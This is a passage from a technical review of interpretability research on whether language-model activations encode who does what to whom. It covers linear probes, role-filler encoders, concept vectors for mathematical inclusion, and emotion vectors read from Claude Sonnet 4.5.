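But the cap depends on the order of subtraction being unrelated to the answer. Suppose a script lists every man-gives sentence before every woman-gives sentence, and always subtracts the later sentence from the earlier one. Then every "different" pair is a man-gives sentence minus a woman-gives sentence. The four differences become 0, 0, 2 and 2, and a cutoff at 1 classifies all four pairs correctly.

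The reported accuracies suggest that something like this happened. The 99.5 percent on one pair of constructions and the 79 percent for the attention head are both above the cap, and the confidence interval for the head starts at 78.4 percent. Denning and colleagues call their classifier linear but don't give the order in which they paired the sentences. Either the order leaked information or the classifier wasn't linear. Their published code should show which.

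In either case, 75 percent was not the real limit, so the cap doesn't explain the poor results for the activations. If the activations had encoded the giver in the same linear way across all 12 constructions, the classifier should have done well on most of them. Instead it did very well on some and worse than guessing on others, which suggests that it relied on something only some constructions share.

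### Naming the subject

Zhang and McCoy instead kept the construction fixed. All their sentences have the form "the linguist will see the student", with 77 occupations as possible subjects and objects and five verbs (see, help, visit, teach and call). Using every combination gives 29,645 sentences. They trained on 80 percent of these and tested on sentences not in the training data.

They studied six models. Three are language models that generate text: Qwen3-8B, OLMo-2-13B and GPT-OSS-20B. They read these models' last-layer activations at the full stop. The other three, ModernBERT, EmbeddingGemma and Qwen3-Embedding-8B, are embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector for uses such as search.

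They fitted a tensor product encoder to each model, learning the word vectors, the role vectors and the final matrix from the training sentences. The encoders reproduced 90 to 94 percent of the variation between sentences in the embedding models and 64 to 74 percent in the language models.

These percentages don't by themselves show that the activations distinguish roles, because much of the variation between sentences comes from which words they contain. The probes are better evidence. A linear probe was trained to identify the subject from among the 77 occupations. If the activation contained only the two people and not their roles, the probe would have to guess between them and would be right about half the time. The probes for ModernBERT identified the subject correctly in 99.3 percent of test sentences and the object in 96.5 percent. For EmbeddingGemma, both figures were above 99.8 percent.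 Accuracy was also high for the language models.

Zhang and McCoy also built probes from the encoder without further training. They approximately inverted its matrix, unbound the subject role and looked for the word vector that matched best. For EmbeddingGemma this worked about as well as a trained probe, and for ModernBERT it was right about nine times in ten. These probes use the same 77 word vectors for subjects and objects, so their success suggests that the activations combine a person with a role rather than having unrelated codes for "linguist as subject" and "linguist as object".

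A test on combinations missing from the training data supports this. The researchers trained encoders for the embedding models on data in which seven occupations never appeared as subjects and seven others never appeared as objects. The encoders reproduced 95 percent of the variation on sentences with the missing combinations, compared with 97 percent on other sentences. An encoder that had memorised each combination separately could not have done this.

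In simple active sentences, then, the full stop contains the information that averaging over both orders cancels. But reading it takes more than the single score that a concept direction gives. Each of these probes computes 77 scores, one for each person who might be the subject, and picks the highest.

### Changing the subject by patching

Zhang and McCoy tested whether the model uses this information by *activation patching*, which means running a model on two prompts and copying an activation from one run into the other. One of their prompts is "the actor will see the student. the student will be seen by the", which the model should continue with "actor". The other prompt replaces "actor" with "linguist". If copying one activation from the linguist prompt changes the answer to "linguist", that activation carries the information that determines the answer.

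Copying worked at the subject's own word in the early layers and at the last word of the prompt in the late layers. The researchers then repeated the experiment, but instead of copying activations, they used the encoder to calculate how the activation should change when a linguist replaces an actor in the subject role, and made that change. Across all layers and tokens, the effects had a correlation of at least 0.9998 with those of copying in each of the three language models.

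This shows that the encoder can predict the effect of changing the subject. It is weaker evidence that the model uses roles, because the prompts allow a shortcut. Only two people appear in them, and the unfinished sentence already mentions the student, so a model that names the other person will always be right, even if it does not represent who sees whom. The patch also replaces one person with another and never reverses the roles of the same two people. A stronger test would use prompts in which both people remain plausible answers and only their roles determine which is correct.

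### Word order or roles

In "the linguist will see the student", the linguist is the subject, the one who sees, and the person mentioned first. Because every sentence in Zhang and McCoy's data follows this pattern, their probes would work equally well if the activations stored only the order of the two people. In the 12 constructions about giving, order doesn't reliably indicate role, and the classifier did poorly on them.

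McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, provide evidence that the activation at a sentence's full stop mainly stores word order. They studied seven language models with up to 27 billion parameters, at five depths in each. First they trained a small six-layer network to reconstruct a whole sentence from this activation. The network reconstructed simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet" correctly every time, in every model and at every depth. One of the models was GPT-2-XL, a larger version of the GPT-2 that Denning and colleagues studied, so the age of the models probably doesn't explain the disagreement.

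They then tested more varied sentences, including passives and sentences with two clauses. In most cases, the network still reconstructed more than half of them word for word. To find out how the activations store these sentences, the researchers fitted encoders with different kinds of roles. One kind identifies a word by its distance from the beginning and end of the sentence. Another uses its grammatical position, such as the subject of the main clause. They fed each encoder's imitation activations to the same network and counted how many sentences it reconstructed. Roles based on distance from the two ends consistently worked better than grammatical roles.

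If an activation stores the order of the words, the roles can still be worked out, but this takes both the order of the names and the voice of the verb. In "Ben is loved by Ana", Ana is the lover because her name comes second and the verb is passive.

| Sentence | First person named | Voice | Lover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana loves Ben | Ana | Active | Ana |
| Ana is loved by Ben | Ana | Passive | Ben |
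| Ben loves Ana | Ben | Active | Ben |
| Ben is loved by Ana | Ben | Passive | Ana |

Ana comes first in one of the two sentences where she is the lover and in one of the two where Ben is. Each pair also has one active and one passive sentence. So if the activation stores order and voice as two separate numbers, its average is the same whether Ana or Ben is the lover. By the LEACE theorem, a linear probe trained on all four sentences can then do no better than a constant guess. A probe trained only on the two active sentences would classify both correctly but get both passive sentences wrong.

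Both sets of results could therefore be true of the same activations. A linear probe can identify the subject in a fixed template because order and role coincide there, and it fails across constructions because the role depends on both order and construction. The evidence for this is indirect, since nobody in these studies ran both tests on the same model. This explanation would be easy to test by training a probe for the agent on active sentences and evaluating it on passives with the same people. Accuracy near 100 percent would suggest that the probe tracks roles, and accuracy near zero would suggest that it tracks word order.

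The result would matter to a researcher who wants a direction for "Ana is the lover". A direction built only from active sentences may represent "Ana comes first" instead. If the model stores word order and voice separately, adding passives to the contrast set to fix this would cancel the direction. The researcher would then have to look at a different token or a later point in the text, where the model has already combined order and voice.

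### Reading roles at the words themselves

One can also probe at the word for each person instead of at the full stop, and the algebra makes a shared direction for a role more plausible at that word. But the word may come too early. At "Ana" in "Ana is loved by Ben", the model hasn't yet processed the words that make Ana the beloved.

In *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, Griffiths and Musolesi (2026) give the model a question followed by a sentence, such as "Who took a walk?" and then "The dog took a long walk in the park". They compute two linear scores at each word of the sentence to mark where the answer begins and ends. Because the question comes first, the model can take it into account at every word of the sentence.

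The researchers trained four small models from scratch on Wikipedia text, the largest with 57 million parameters, not counting its word vectors. They then froze the layers that combine information across words and trained only the two scores and the word vectors. As a baseline, they did the same with models whose frozen layers were random. They measured F1, which combines how much of the correct answer the probe finds with how much of its answer is correct.

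| F1 (percent) | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Random layers | 24.2 | 26.1 |
| Layers trained on Wikipedia, then frozen | 36.4 | 44.7 |
| All layers trained on the questions | 44.6 | 65.8 |

Learning to predict words thus helped with finding roles, but training on the questions themselves helped further, especially in the largest model. The trainable word vectors can't explain the gain over random layers, because the baseline had them too, and on their own they give the same result for "the dog bit the child" and "the child bit the dog".

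The scores are still weak evidence about whether a probe can tell lover from beloved. Many of the questions are about where or when something happened, and others can be answered with common sense, since a dog and a walk can only be related by the dog taking the walk. Denning and colleagues raise this objection to earlier probes on everyday text, so they used only sentences that still make sense when the two parties are swapped. The models are also so small that the gap between probing and full training may not hold for larger ones.

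Larger models can work out roles when a task requires it. McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-OSS-20B to turn active sentences into passives, including ones as complex as "The swimmer who the polite politician advised avoided the accountant near the clever gardener," and it got 94 percent of them right. Converting that example correctly requires identifying who avoided whom among four people. The result doesn't show whether the model does this at the full stop or only while writing the answer.

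## Concept vectors tested against the exact relations of mathematics

In sentences about people, roles are hard to separate from word order, and loving has no exact definition to check a vector against. Mathematics avoids both problems. A *group* is a collection of things with a rule for combining any two of them that meets a few conditions, such as the integers with addition. A group is *abelian* if the order of combining never matters, as in 3 + 5 = 5 + 3. Every abelian group is a group, but not every group is abelian. This is true by definition, however a text phrases it, so researchers know the right answer in advance.

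Gangloff used exact mathematical relations to test difference-of-means vectors. He found that the vectors reflect how closely two concepts are related but not which one includes the other, although the models represent a similar asymmetry.

### The concepts and the texts

Of the 201 concepts in the collection, 101 are structures, such as group, ring and tree. The others are proof techniques, constructions, properties, theorems and 18 specific objects, such as the integers. Gangloff arranged the structures in an *inclusion graph*, with an arrow from each structure to the more general ones that cover all its instances. He left out arrows that follow from others. A structure's *ancestors* are all the structures reachable from it by following arrows. For example, the arrows from "abelian group" lead to "group", then "monoid", then "semigroup". The distance between two structures is the number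 of steps on the shortest path between them, ignoring the direction of the arrows.

Llama 3.1 8B wrote up to 90 short texts for each concept, in several styles and difficulty levels. It was instructed not to name the concept, but 38 percent of the texts do. Gangloff read the activation at the last token of each text in four other models: three DeepSeek reasoning models with 7, 8 and 32 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba.

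Centring, or subtracting the average over all the concepts, mattered a great deal. When Gangloff instead subtracted the average for general mathematical texts, the vectors of different concepts were nearly parallel. In the 7B DeepSeek model, texts about a structure then scored 96 percent as high on its parent's vector as the parent's own texts did, and 86 percent as high on the vectors of unrelated structures. With centring, these figures were 76 percent and −3 percent.

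For comparison, Gangloff built a second set of concept vectors without any language model. He described each text by its words and pairs of neighbouring words, giving more weight to those that are frequent in the text and rare elsewhere, and compressed the result to 512 numbers. He then averaged and subtracted these lists of numbers exactly as he had the activations. If such *word statistics* do as well as a model's activations on a test, passing it doesn't show that the concept vectors from the activations contain more than information about vocabulary.

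### Containment and directionality

Both tests of inclusion use a ratio. For example, r(abelian group → group) is the average score of texts about abelian groups on the vector for "group", divided by the average score of texts about groups on that vector. A ratio of 1 means the texts about abelian groups score as high as the texts about groups, and 0 means they score no higher than an average text.

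*Containment* measures whether a structure's texts score higher on its ancestors than on unrelated structures. Ancestors also tend to be closer in the graph, so Gangloff compared each ancestor only with unrelated structures at the same distance, and only at distances of three steps or more. The containment score is the share of these comparisons in which the ancestor has the higher ratio.

*Directionality* is the share of ancestor pairs in which the ratio is higher in the correct direction. A text about abelian groups is also about groups, but the reverse need not hold, so r(abelian group → group) should exceed r(group → abelian group).

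For both scores, 0.5 is what guessing would give. These are the results at layer 16, for 97 structures and 520 ancestor pairs, with 95 percent confidence intervals:

| | Containment | Directionality |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, 7B | 0.55 (0.43 to 0.66) | 0.56 (0.47 to 0.65) |
| DeepSeek, 8B | 0.51 (0.39 to 0.64) | 0.57 (0.49 to 0.65) |
| DeepSeek, 32B | 0.50 (0.38 to 0.63) | 0.57 (0.48 to 0.66) |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.52 (0.41 to 0.64) | 0.54 (0.45 to 0.62) |
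| Word statistics | 0.50 (0.39 to 0.62) | 0.47 (0.38 to 0.58) |

Every interval includes chance, but the intervals are wide enough to allow a modest effect. Two other layers and smaller sets of texts from Wikipedia gave similar results. In the 7B DeepSeek model, the average ratio was 0.42 for ancestors and 0.37 for unrelated structures at three steps, and 0.26 and 0.18 at five steps.

These averages also show that the vectors capture distance, since the ratio falls steadily as the distance grows. Without the matching for distance, this effect alone would have made the vectors seem to encode inclusion. When Gangloff compared parents with unrelated structures at any distance, the ratio separated them with an AUC of 0.90.

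### What the directionality score can detect

The formula for the ratio limits what the directionality score can show. Averaging the scores of texts about abelian groups on the vector for "group" gives the dot product of the two concept vectors, and so does averaging the other way round. The ratios are therefore

$$r(c \to c') = \frac{v_c\cdot v_{c'}}{D_{c'}}, \qquad r(c' \to c) = \frac{v_c\cdot v_{c'}}{D_c}$$

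where D is roughly the squared length of a concept's vector. The numerator is the same in both, like the part that a role-swapped pair of sentences shares. If it is positive, only the lengths decide which ratio is larger.

If the vector for "group" is (1, 0) and the vector for "abelian group" is (1, 1), the more specific concept is the general one plus a component at a right angle to it. Their dot product is 1 and their squared lengths are 1 and 2, so the ratio from abelian group to group is 1 and the ratio in the other direction is 0.5. Park and colleagues proposed this kind of geometry for categories of words in 2025. If it held here, directionality would be perfect and every ancestor would have a ratio of 1. The measured averages were 0.72 to 0.85 for parents and 0.52 to 0.59 one step further up.

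The test checks whether vectors for general concepts are reliably shorter than those for their special cases. The near-chance results suggest that they aren't, but another comparison of the same vectors might still recover the direction of the relation.

*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) uses a comparison that treats the two concepts differently. It estimates a direction for each of many attributes, such as "can fly" and "lays eggs", and scores every concept on all of them. A formula then checks whether one concept has the attributes that are prominent in the other. An eagle has the typical attributes of a bird, but a bird needn't have all those of an eagle. With activations from Llama 3.1 8B, this method predicted which animal terms fall under which others with an F1 of 77 percent, compared with 67 percent for a baseline built from plain averages.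 The result is stronger evidence that the method detects which term falls under the other, and not just that the two are close, if many of the wrong pairs in the test were correct pairs in reverse.

### How much the words alone explain

Word statistics also captured the distances in the inclusion graph. After Gangloff removed the part of the models' ratios that he could predict from the word-statistics ratios, the remainder no longer fell with distance. So the part of the mathematical structure that concept vectors reflect could come entirely from vocabulary.

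Word statistics also predicted which concept a text is about more accurately, with an average AUC of 0.98. The models' last-token activations reached 0.72 to 0.79 in all layers except the early ones and the last. Averaging activations over all tokens raised this to between 0.95 and 0.97, so much of the gap comes from reading only the last token. The last-token activations did contain some information that the word statistics lacked, since they still separated concepts with an AUC of 0.59 to 0.64 among texts that word statistics scored about equally.

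In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) help explain why vocabulary accounts for so much. Words close together in a hierarchy, such as "tree" and "plant", appear near each other in text more often than words further apart in the hierarchy. From this alone, they predicted that the main directions of variation among word vectors would first separate animals from plants, then birds from fish. They confirmed the prediction in word2vec, an older method that gives each word a single vector, and found the same pattern in the output vectors of Gemma 2B.

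"Owl" appears near "bird" exactly as often as "bird" appears near "owl", so a count of joint appearances doesn't show which concept includes the other. Words at different levels of the hierarchy may still differ in ways that indicate how general they are. If we already know that one of two concepts includes the other, those differences would be enough to tell which one does.

Gangloff's other comparisons gave similar results. Going from "monoid" to "group", or from "semiring" to "ring", adds the requirement that every element has an inverse. If the vectors combined as definitions do, both steps would go in about the same direction. The average cosine between such steps was only 0.03 to 0.06 in the models, compared with 0.17 in word statistics. Concept vectors could also detect which proof techniques a model was using in its written reasoning, with an AUC of 0.74 to 0.80, but word statistics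 did about as well. Without the contribution of word statistics, detection fell to chance among problems from the same area of mathematics.

### Objects that almost qualify

The concept vectors could have missed inclusion because the models don't represent it. To check this, Gangloff turned to the related question of whether a particular object is an instance of a structure. The integers are an abelian group. S₃, the group of all ways to rearrange three things, is not abelian, because making two rearrangements in a different order can give a different result. "S₃ is an abelian group" is therefore a *near miss*, meaning that it is false but S₃ is an instance of the next more general structure, a group.

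Gangloff wrote 2,604 statements of the form "x is a c" or "x is not a c", including 264 near misses. He trained a linear probe on last-token activations to predict whether a statement was true, and tested it on structures left out of training. The probe separated near misses from true statements with an AUC of about 0.85 in the 7B DeepSeek model and 0.98 in the 32B model. A probe on word counts had an AUC of only 0.20 on unseen structures.

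He also checked whether the probe was just learning which objects belong to many structures. When he removed information about the structure from the activations, the AUC fell below 0.5, so the probe needs both the object and the structure.

But this probe detects whether a statement is true, not which party stands in which role. It resembles the "yes" direction in the exclusive-or example about Ana and Ben. The model has already combined the object with the structure, and the probe detects the result. To use the probe to find out whether the integers are an abelian group, a researcher must first write that statement and know what it says.

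The ordinary concept vectors did poorly on the same question. Their AUC for separating a structure's instances from other objects was 0.44 to 0.67, about the same as for word statistics. Texts about S₃ scored higher on "abelian group" than texts about the integers. S₃ is the standard first example of a group that isn't abelian, so texts about it often discuss whether the order of multiplication matters. Negation also had little effect on the scores, with "the integers are not a field" scoring about the same as "the integers are a field".

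### The same subtraction with different choices

Gangloff next computed two other difference-of-means directions, each the average activation for objects that qualify minus the average for objects that don't. For the *statement direction*, he read the activations at the end of statements such as "the integers are an abelian group." For the *question direction*, he read them at the end of the object's name in questions such as "Is S₃ an abelian group?" When scoring an object, he left its own statements and questions out of the direction.

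The table gives AUCs for the 32B model. The instance texts are about the objects and never name a structure from the relevant family.

| Tested on | Concept vector | Statement direction | Question direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instance texts | 0.54–0.59 | 0.55–0.76 | 0.73–0.89 |
| Statements | 0.45–0.67 | 0.80–0.91 | 0.66–0.73 |
| Questions | 0.44–0.52 | 0.60–0.70 | 0.82–0.89 |

In the 7B model, the question direction reached 0.84 to 0.87 on questions and 0.85 to 0.89 on instance texts.

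All three columns come from subtracting one average from another, so that method alone doesn't explain why the concept vector fails. Gangloff attributes the failure to the choice of texts, the position at which he read them and the average he subtracted. The question direction changes all three at once, so the comparison doesn't show how much each one matters, and he proposes testing every combination. The statement direction keeps the last token as the reading position and still works well on statements, which hints that the reading position may not be the main cause.

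Gangloff also sorted the examples for the variants, but not those for the concept vector, by whether the object qualifies. The variants' labels therefore already contained the distinction he was looking for, just as labels do when a researcher groups sentences by whether Ana is the lover.

The question direction also represents less than its name suggests. At "S₃" in "Is S₃ an abelian group?", the model hasn't yet read which structure the question is about, so the activation can only contain what the model associates with S₃. A direction built there for "abelian group" therefore represents a property of single objects, just as "married to Cleopatra" is a property of Antony.

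Gangloff also tested both variants on the hardest cases, six *minimal contrasts*, each with a structure and two similar objects, only one of which is an example of it. One compares the integers with S₃ for "abelian group", and another compares the fractions with the integers for "field". On instance texts, neither variant got more than two right. The AUC can still be high because most of its comparisons are between objects that differ more. The test was also small, and a contrast counted as right only if the difference was statistically significant.

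### Steering

Adding the vectors to a running model had little effect. Gangloff added a parent's vector while a model continued a text about one of the parent's special cases. The effect followed the vector only in a narrow range of strengths, which for the 32B model was 0.15 to 0.55 times the typical activation length. Beyond that range, the text became incoherent. Within it, the parent's name rose in frequency from 0.51 to at most 0.73 per 100 words in the 7B model. On unrelated prompts such as "How many seconds are in a week?", another language model acting as judge detected no more of the concept in the steered text, though it did detect a single sentence about the concept when Gangloff inserted one. The vectors were nearly perpendicular to the directions that most increase the probability of the concepts' names, much more so than emotion vectors are. A direction can detect a topic without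 making the model write about it, so the weak steering doesn't explain why the vectors miss inclusion.

### From abelian groups to Ana and Ben

Inclusion and membership are both asymmetric, but their two parties can't trade places the way Ana and Ben can in "Ana loves Ben". "Group" always includes "abelian group", so one number for how general each concept is would be enough to tell which includes the other. Fixed numbers for Ana and Ben couldn't show who loves whom, because Ana may be the lover in one sentence and the beloved in the next. In a membership statement such as "the integers are an abelian group", the two parties are of different kinds, and the reversed sentence makes no sense.

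None of the 201 vectors represents the relation of inclusion. The directionality test compares the vector for "group" with the vector for "abelian group", but for loving we want to know what a single vector contains about two roles, the lover and the loved. A closer mathematical test would use a two-place concept such as "divides". A researcher could build a vector from texts about divisibility and use it to score "3 divides 12" and "12 divides 3". Only the first is true, so the test would need further examples to separate truth from roles.

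Gangloff's results are therefore only indirect evidence about loving, blaming and trusting. The finding that carries over best is that the same formula can capture or miss an asymmetric property, depending on the contrast set.

His best reading position doesn't carry over unchanged. A model can associate "S₃" with being non-abelian as soon as it reads the name, because it learned this in training. But the name "Ana" doesn't reveal whether she will turn out to be the lover, so the activation must come from a later token, such as a second mention of her name.

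Gangloff's suggestion of reading a relation at the tokens of both objects leaves open how to combine the two activations. Adding them would give the same result in either order, while subtracting one from the other gives a vector that changes sign when the order is reversed. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2024) shows the benefit of subtraction for grammar. An earlier method, the structural probe, measures the distance between two words' activations after a linear transformation. Distance has no direction, so it can't distinguish "The cat chases the mouse" from "The mouse chases the cat". The paper's own probe uses the difference between the two activations, including its direction. It identified the type of grammatical link with an AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.74 for the structural probe. However, the links it recovers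 are grammatical and don't always show who acts on whom, because the subject of a passive sentence is the one acted on.

Using both words' activations helps less when the words come from different sentences. In *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models*, Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2026) trained a probe that multiplies the activations of two words through a learned matrix, so their order can affect the result. A pair such as "robin" and "bird" counted as correct only if the probe recognised the relation in both orders. For "is a kind of", the best language model scored 0.18 above a probe trained on random vectors, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each word came from its own sentence and was new to the probe. For Ana and Ben, a researcher would take both activations from the sentence that relates them, which is closer to the grammatical case.

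One could also ask a question about the sentence and read the activation at the end of the question. Zhou (2026) did this in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, using lists of facts such as "Alice loves Bob. Carol loves David." The activation depended mainly on which fact the question was about and whether it asked for the lover or the beloved. In three models, the average activation for each combination explained 65 to 82 percent of the variation between questions on new lists. The identity of the named person had much less influence.

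This makes role information available, but it adds a confound. In simpler lists about who eats what, Zhou averaged the change in activation when the question switched from one person to another. The resulting direction tracked the order in which the list mentioned the facts. When he reversed the facts, the direction nearly reversed, with cosines between −0.82 and −0.93. A researcher who contrasts questions about Ana with questions about Ben could end up with a direction for "the fact mentioned second", unless each person's fact comes first equally often.

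## Reading emotion, trust and blame in activations

In April 2026, Sofroniew and colleagues extracted emotion vectors for 171 words, including "loving", from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Many other words on their list, such as "grateful", "jealous", "resentful" and "hateful", also describe feelings about someone. The researchers checked in several ways whose emotion the vectors represent, so their study comes closer than the mathematical tests to addressing who loves whom. There is less work on trust and blame, and it treats the two roles differently.

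### From stories to emotion vectors

Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the texts itself. For each emotion and each of 100 topics, such as "A neighbor wants to install a fence", it wrote 12 stories of about a paragraph, for a total of 205,200. Under the prompt, each story had to follow a character who feels the emotion and could not use the emotion word or its direct synonyms, so it had to convey the feeling through actions, thoughts and body language.

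The researchers ran the stories through the model and averaged the activations over all tokens from the 50th onward, by which point they expected the emotion to be apparent. They averaged the results over the stories for each emotion and subtracted the average over all emotions. Finally, they found the main directions that together account for half of the variation in activations on emotionally neutral dialogues, and removed them from every vector. Most of their results come from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

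The prompt specifies who feels the emotion but not whom it is about. In the sample stories for "loving", a man leaves a fence board loose so that a neighbour's dog can keep visiting him, a father travels to all his daughter's Rubik's cube competitions, and a former student records her memories of the teacher who kept her from dropping out. Each story follows the person who loves, and the labels don't record whom or what that person loves.

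Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated the extraction on a version of Gemma 2 27B without chat training, using 205,200 new stories from the same Claude model. Hollowell read 300 of the stories and judged that 298 clearly showed the intended emotion. Hollowell also looked for stories that give the emotion to someone other than the viewpoint character, and neither of the two failures was of this kind. Only one person judged the stories, but it seems safe to say that the viewpoint character nearly always has the emotion. Hollowell didn't check whom the emotion is about.

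All 171 sets of stories follow the person who has the emotion, so the subtraction should cancel that slant. The object of the emotion is another matter, because love needs an object while sleepiness doesn't. In the tensor product notation, let p be the term for loving, p̄ the average term over all emotions, r₂ the role of the object and m the average vector of the objects. If a share q of all the stories have an object, and every loving story does, the subtraction leaves

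$$v = (p - \bar p) + (1-q)\, m\otimes r_2$$

If q is 0.6, for example, 40 percent of the object term remains. The vector might then respond a little to the presence of someone to love, but it still would not indicate which party that is.

### Where the loving vector rises

The researchers measured the vectors on 12 user messages, each implying a different emotion without naming it. They read the activation at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the reply. The loving vector was active there for all 12 messages, including those from a user whose dog had died, one with an eviction notice and one whose home was being broken into.

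In eight more messages, the user's mood differed from the one we would expect in the reply. One user was nervous about AI, another complained that the last answer was useless, and a third had to write a boring sales report. In every case, the loving score rose substantially between the end of the user's message and the colon. Emotion scores at the colon correlated at 0.87 with the average scores over the first 20 tokens of the model's reply, compared with 0.59 for scores at the end of the user's message. A high loving score at the colon therefore usually means the reply will be caring, whatever the user feels.

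The loving score doesn't show whom the love is for. One of the 12 users, married for 30 years, still felt grateful every morning to wake up next to their partner and wanted ideas for an anniversary gift. The score before the reply could reflect the user's love for the partner, the Assistant's warmth towards the user, or the topic of the reply.

Sometimes the score doesn't match the feelings of anyone in the text. In another test, a user reports feeling great after taking Tylenol and asks for help getting more. When the researchers raised the dose in the message from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, a dangerous amount, the "terrified" score rose in the later layers, even on the user's cheerful words. They interpret this as the model's assessment of the situation. A monitor that treated every score on a user's message as a measure of the user's mood would misread this case.

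### Two people with different feelings

To test whether the vectors can distinguish two people's emotions, the researchers wrote 16 texts that give two people different emotions and then mention both again. One text might say that one friend is calm and another is nervous, and later refer to the calm friend as "her". At "her", the calm score was low in the early layers and rose in the later ones, while the nervous score stayed low. When the text mentioned the nervous friend, the nervous score rose in the later layers and the calm score stayed low.

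The model had evidently connected each emotion with the right person. But the calm vector is the same wherever one reads it, so only the word "her" identifies the person. An operator would have to work out whom each name or pronoun refers to before using the scores. Looking for the highest score in a text would not replace this step, because when Hollowell ran the Gemma vectors over natural documents, at least 52 percent of them peaked on a token with no conceptual content.

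These texts also don't relate the two people to each other. One friend's calm is not about the other friend, whereas in "Ana loves Ben", Ben is part of what makes the text about love. So we can't confidently infer from the result that the loving vector would behave the same way after that sentence, rising at a later mention of Ana and staying lower at a later mention of Ben.

### The search for a lasting mood

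A direction that carried a character's mood at every token would be much easier to use. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for one using dialogues that begin by describing a character's emotion. In some dialogues the character expresses the emotion, and in others the character hides it, discusses a neutral topic, writes a story or talks about other people. They trained a probe on all the dialogues together to identify the emotion from 15 options, so guessing would be right 6.7 percent of the time.

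| What the character does | Probe accuracy (percent) |
|---|---|
| Expresses the emotion | 71.3 |
| Hides it | 76.0 |
| Discusses a neutral topic | 38.6 |
| Writes a story | 76.0 |
| Discusses other people | 82.6 |

These figures come from dialogues of the same kinds as the training data. On natural documents, the probe's scores were very low, and the highest-scoring passages contained little recognisable emotion. The researchers suspect that the probe had learned quirks of the synthetic dialogues. They suggest that if the model maintains a lasting mood for each character, it stores that mood in a nonlinear form or at earlier tokens, from which attention can retrieve it when needed. The second possibility fits the example of the two friends, whose emotions reappeared when the text mentioned them again.

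### Present speaker and other speaker

Changing the contrast set worked better. The researchers had a model write dialogues between a human and an AI assistant, and randomly chose an emotion for each speaker. They could then average activations over the human's turns or the assistant's turns, and sort the dialogues by the human's emotion or the assistant's.

| Tokens averaged | Sorted by the human's emotion | Sorted by the assistant's emotion |
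|---|---|---|
| Human's turns | Present speaker | Other speaker |
| Assistant's turns | Other speaker | Present speaker |

The two present-speaker vectors for an emotion were very similar, as were the two other-speaker vectors, but present-speaker and other-speaker vectors were nearly orthogonal. The model therefore uses one direction for "the person speaking now is angry" and another for "the other person is angry", and these directions are the same whichever party is the AI. Replacing "Human" and "Assistant" with generic names gave nearly the same vectors. The original vectors from stories were closer to the present-speaker vectors, which makes sense if the model treats a story's main character somewhat like a speaker.

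A simple model shows why sorting the same activations differently can give unrelated directions. Suppose the activation on a turn is s(e) + o(f), where e is the speaker's emotion and f is the other party's. Because the two emotions are independent, averaging over all turns with a loving speaker gives s(loving) plus the average of o over all emotions. After subtracting the overall average, we have

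$$v_{\text{present}} = s(\text{loving}) - \bar s, \qquad v_{\text{other}} = o(\text{loving}) - \bar o$$

where the second vector comes from sorting by the other party's emotion. Nothing forces s and o to point the same way. The derivation does need the emotions to be independent in the finished texts, and Sofroniew and colleagues point out that the model may have followed the instructions better for pairs of emotions that seemed natural to it.

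In a chat, the operator always knows whose turn it is, so they could track the user's anger by using the present-speaker vector on the user's turns and the other-speaker vector on the assistant's. The difference of means can therefore recover whether the present speaker or the other speaker has an emotion, if the contrast set separates those two cases.

### Toward whom the emotion is directed

None of these experiments separates emotions by their object. The dialogue prompt gives each party an emotion but doesn't specify whom it is about. In a dialogue about a neighbour's fence, an angry user might be angry with the neighbour or with the AI, and both kinds of dialogue go into the same average.

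The other-speaker vectors partly resemble present-speaker vectors for other emotions, which may hint at whether the emotion is directed at the present speaker. The vector for "the other speaker is angry" is closest to those for being sorry, guilty and docile, with cosines of 0.34 to 0.36 for the first two and 0.33 for the third. Apologising makes most sense if the anger is directed at the person apologising, but it could also be a standard way to calm anyone who is angry. The vector for "the other speaker is loving" is closest to those for grief-stricken and heartbroken, and neither "grateful" nor "thankful" is among the top six, so the pattern doesn't suggest that the present speaker is the one being loved. Perhaps the dialogues mostly show love as comfort for someone in distress.

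The study comes closest to varying the object in an appendix on hidden emotions. The researchers obtained "deflection" vectors by averaging over dialogues in which a speaker conceals an emotion. The one for anger is active on phrases such as "I am not angry" and has little similarity to the ordinary anger vector. They compared messages about an injustice, such as a neighbour who beats his children, with messages from users who are dissatisfied with the AI. The anger-deflection vector was active only for the dissatisfied users. It was active on the Assistant's reply, where the ordinary anger vector was not. The object of the anger differs between the two sets of messages, but so do the topic, the wording and the tone of the reply. The researchers designed the comparison to study concealment, and it can't isolate the effect of the object.

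Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, calls the speaker representations "relationally indexed". The description fits if the relation is between the person with the emotion and the current speaker. Zare also argues that some emotions can't be told apart without considering their object. Anger and indignation can feel equally bad and equally intense, but anger responds to a slight against oneself and indignation to the violation of a norm. "Angry" and "indignant" are both on the list of 171, so the difference between their vectors would be a reasonable place to look for what kind of object an emotion has, though it wouldn't identify the person.

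### Trust between a reader and an author

In *Do You Trust Me?*, Yeo, Churina and Jaidka (2026) studied how three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters represent trustworthiness. They used 1,400 first-person accounts of buying and using products. Readers had rated on a five-point scale how trustworthy each account seemed, and the researchers counted ratings of 3 or more as high.

They read the output of every attention head at the last token of each account. For each head, they first compared the average size of the activation on high-trust and low-trust accounts. This gives one number per head rather than a direction, but it showed differences in all three models. They then trained a linear probe on each head. The most accurate probe reached 66.5 percent in Llama 3.1, 66.9 percent in Mistral and 61.8 percent in Qwen 2.5.

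These results are weaker than they look, because each is the best score from many heads. Llama has 1,024 heads, and the test set has about 280 accounts. If the two classes were equally common and no head contained relevant information, the best of 1,024 independent heads would reach about 60 percent by chance. Heads in the same model aren't independent, which lowers that figure somewhat. The results for Llama and Mistral are probably better than chance would produce, but Qwen's could be close to that level.

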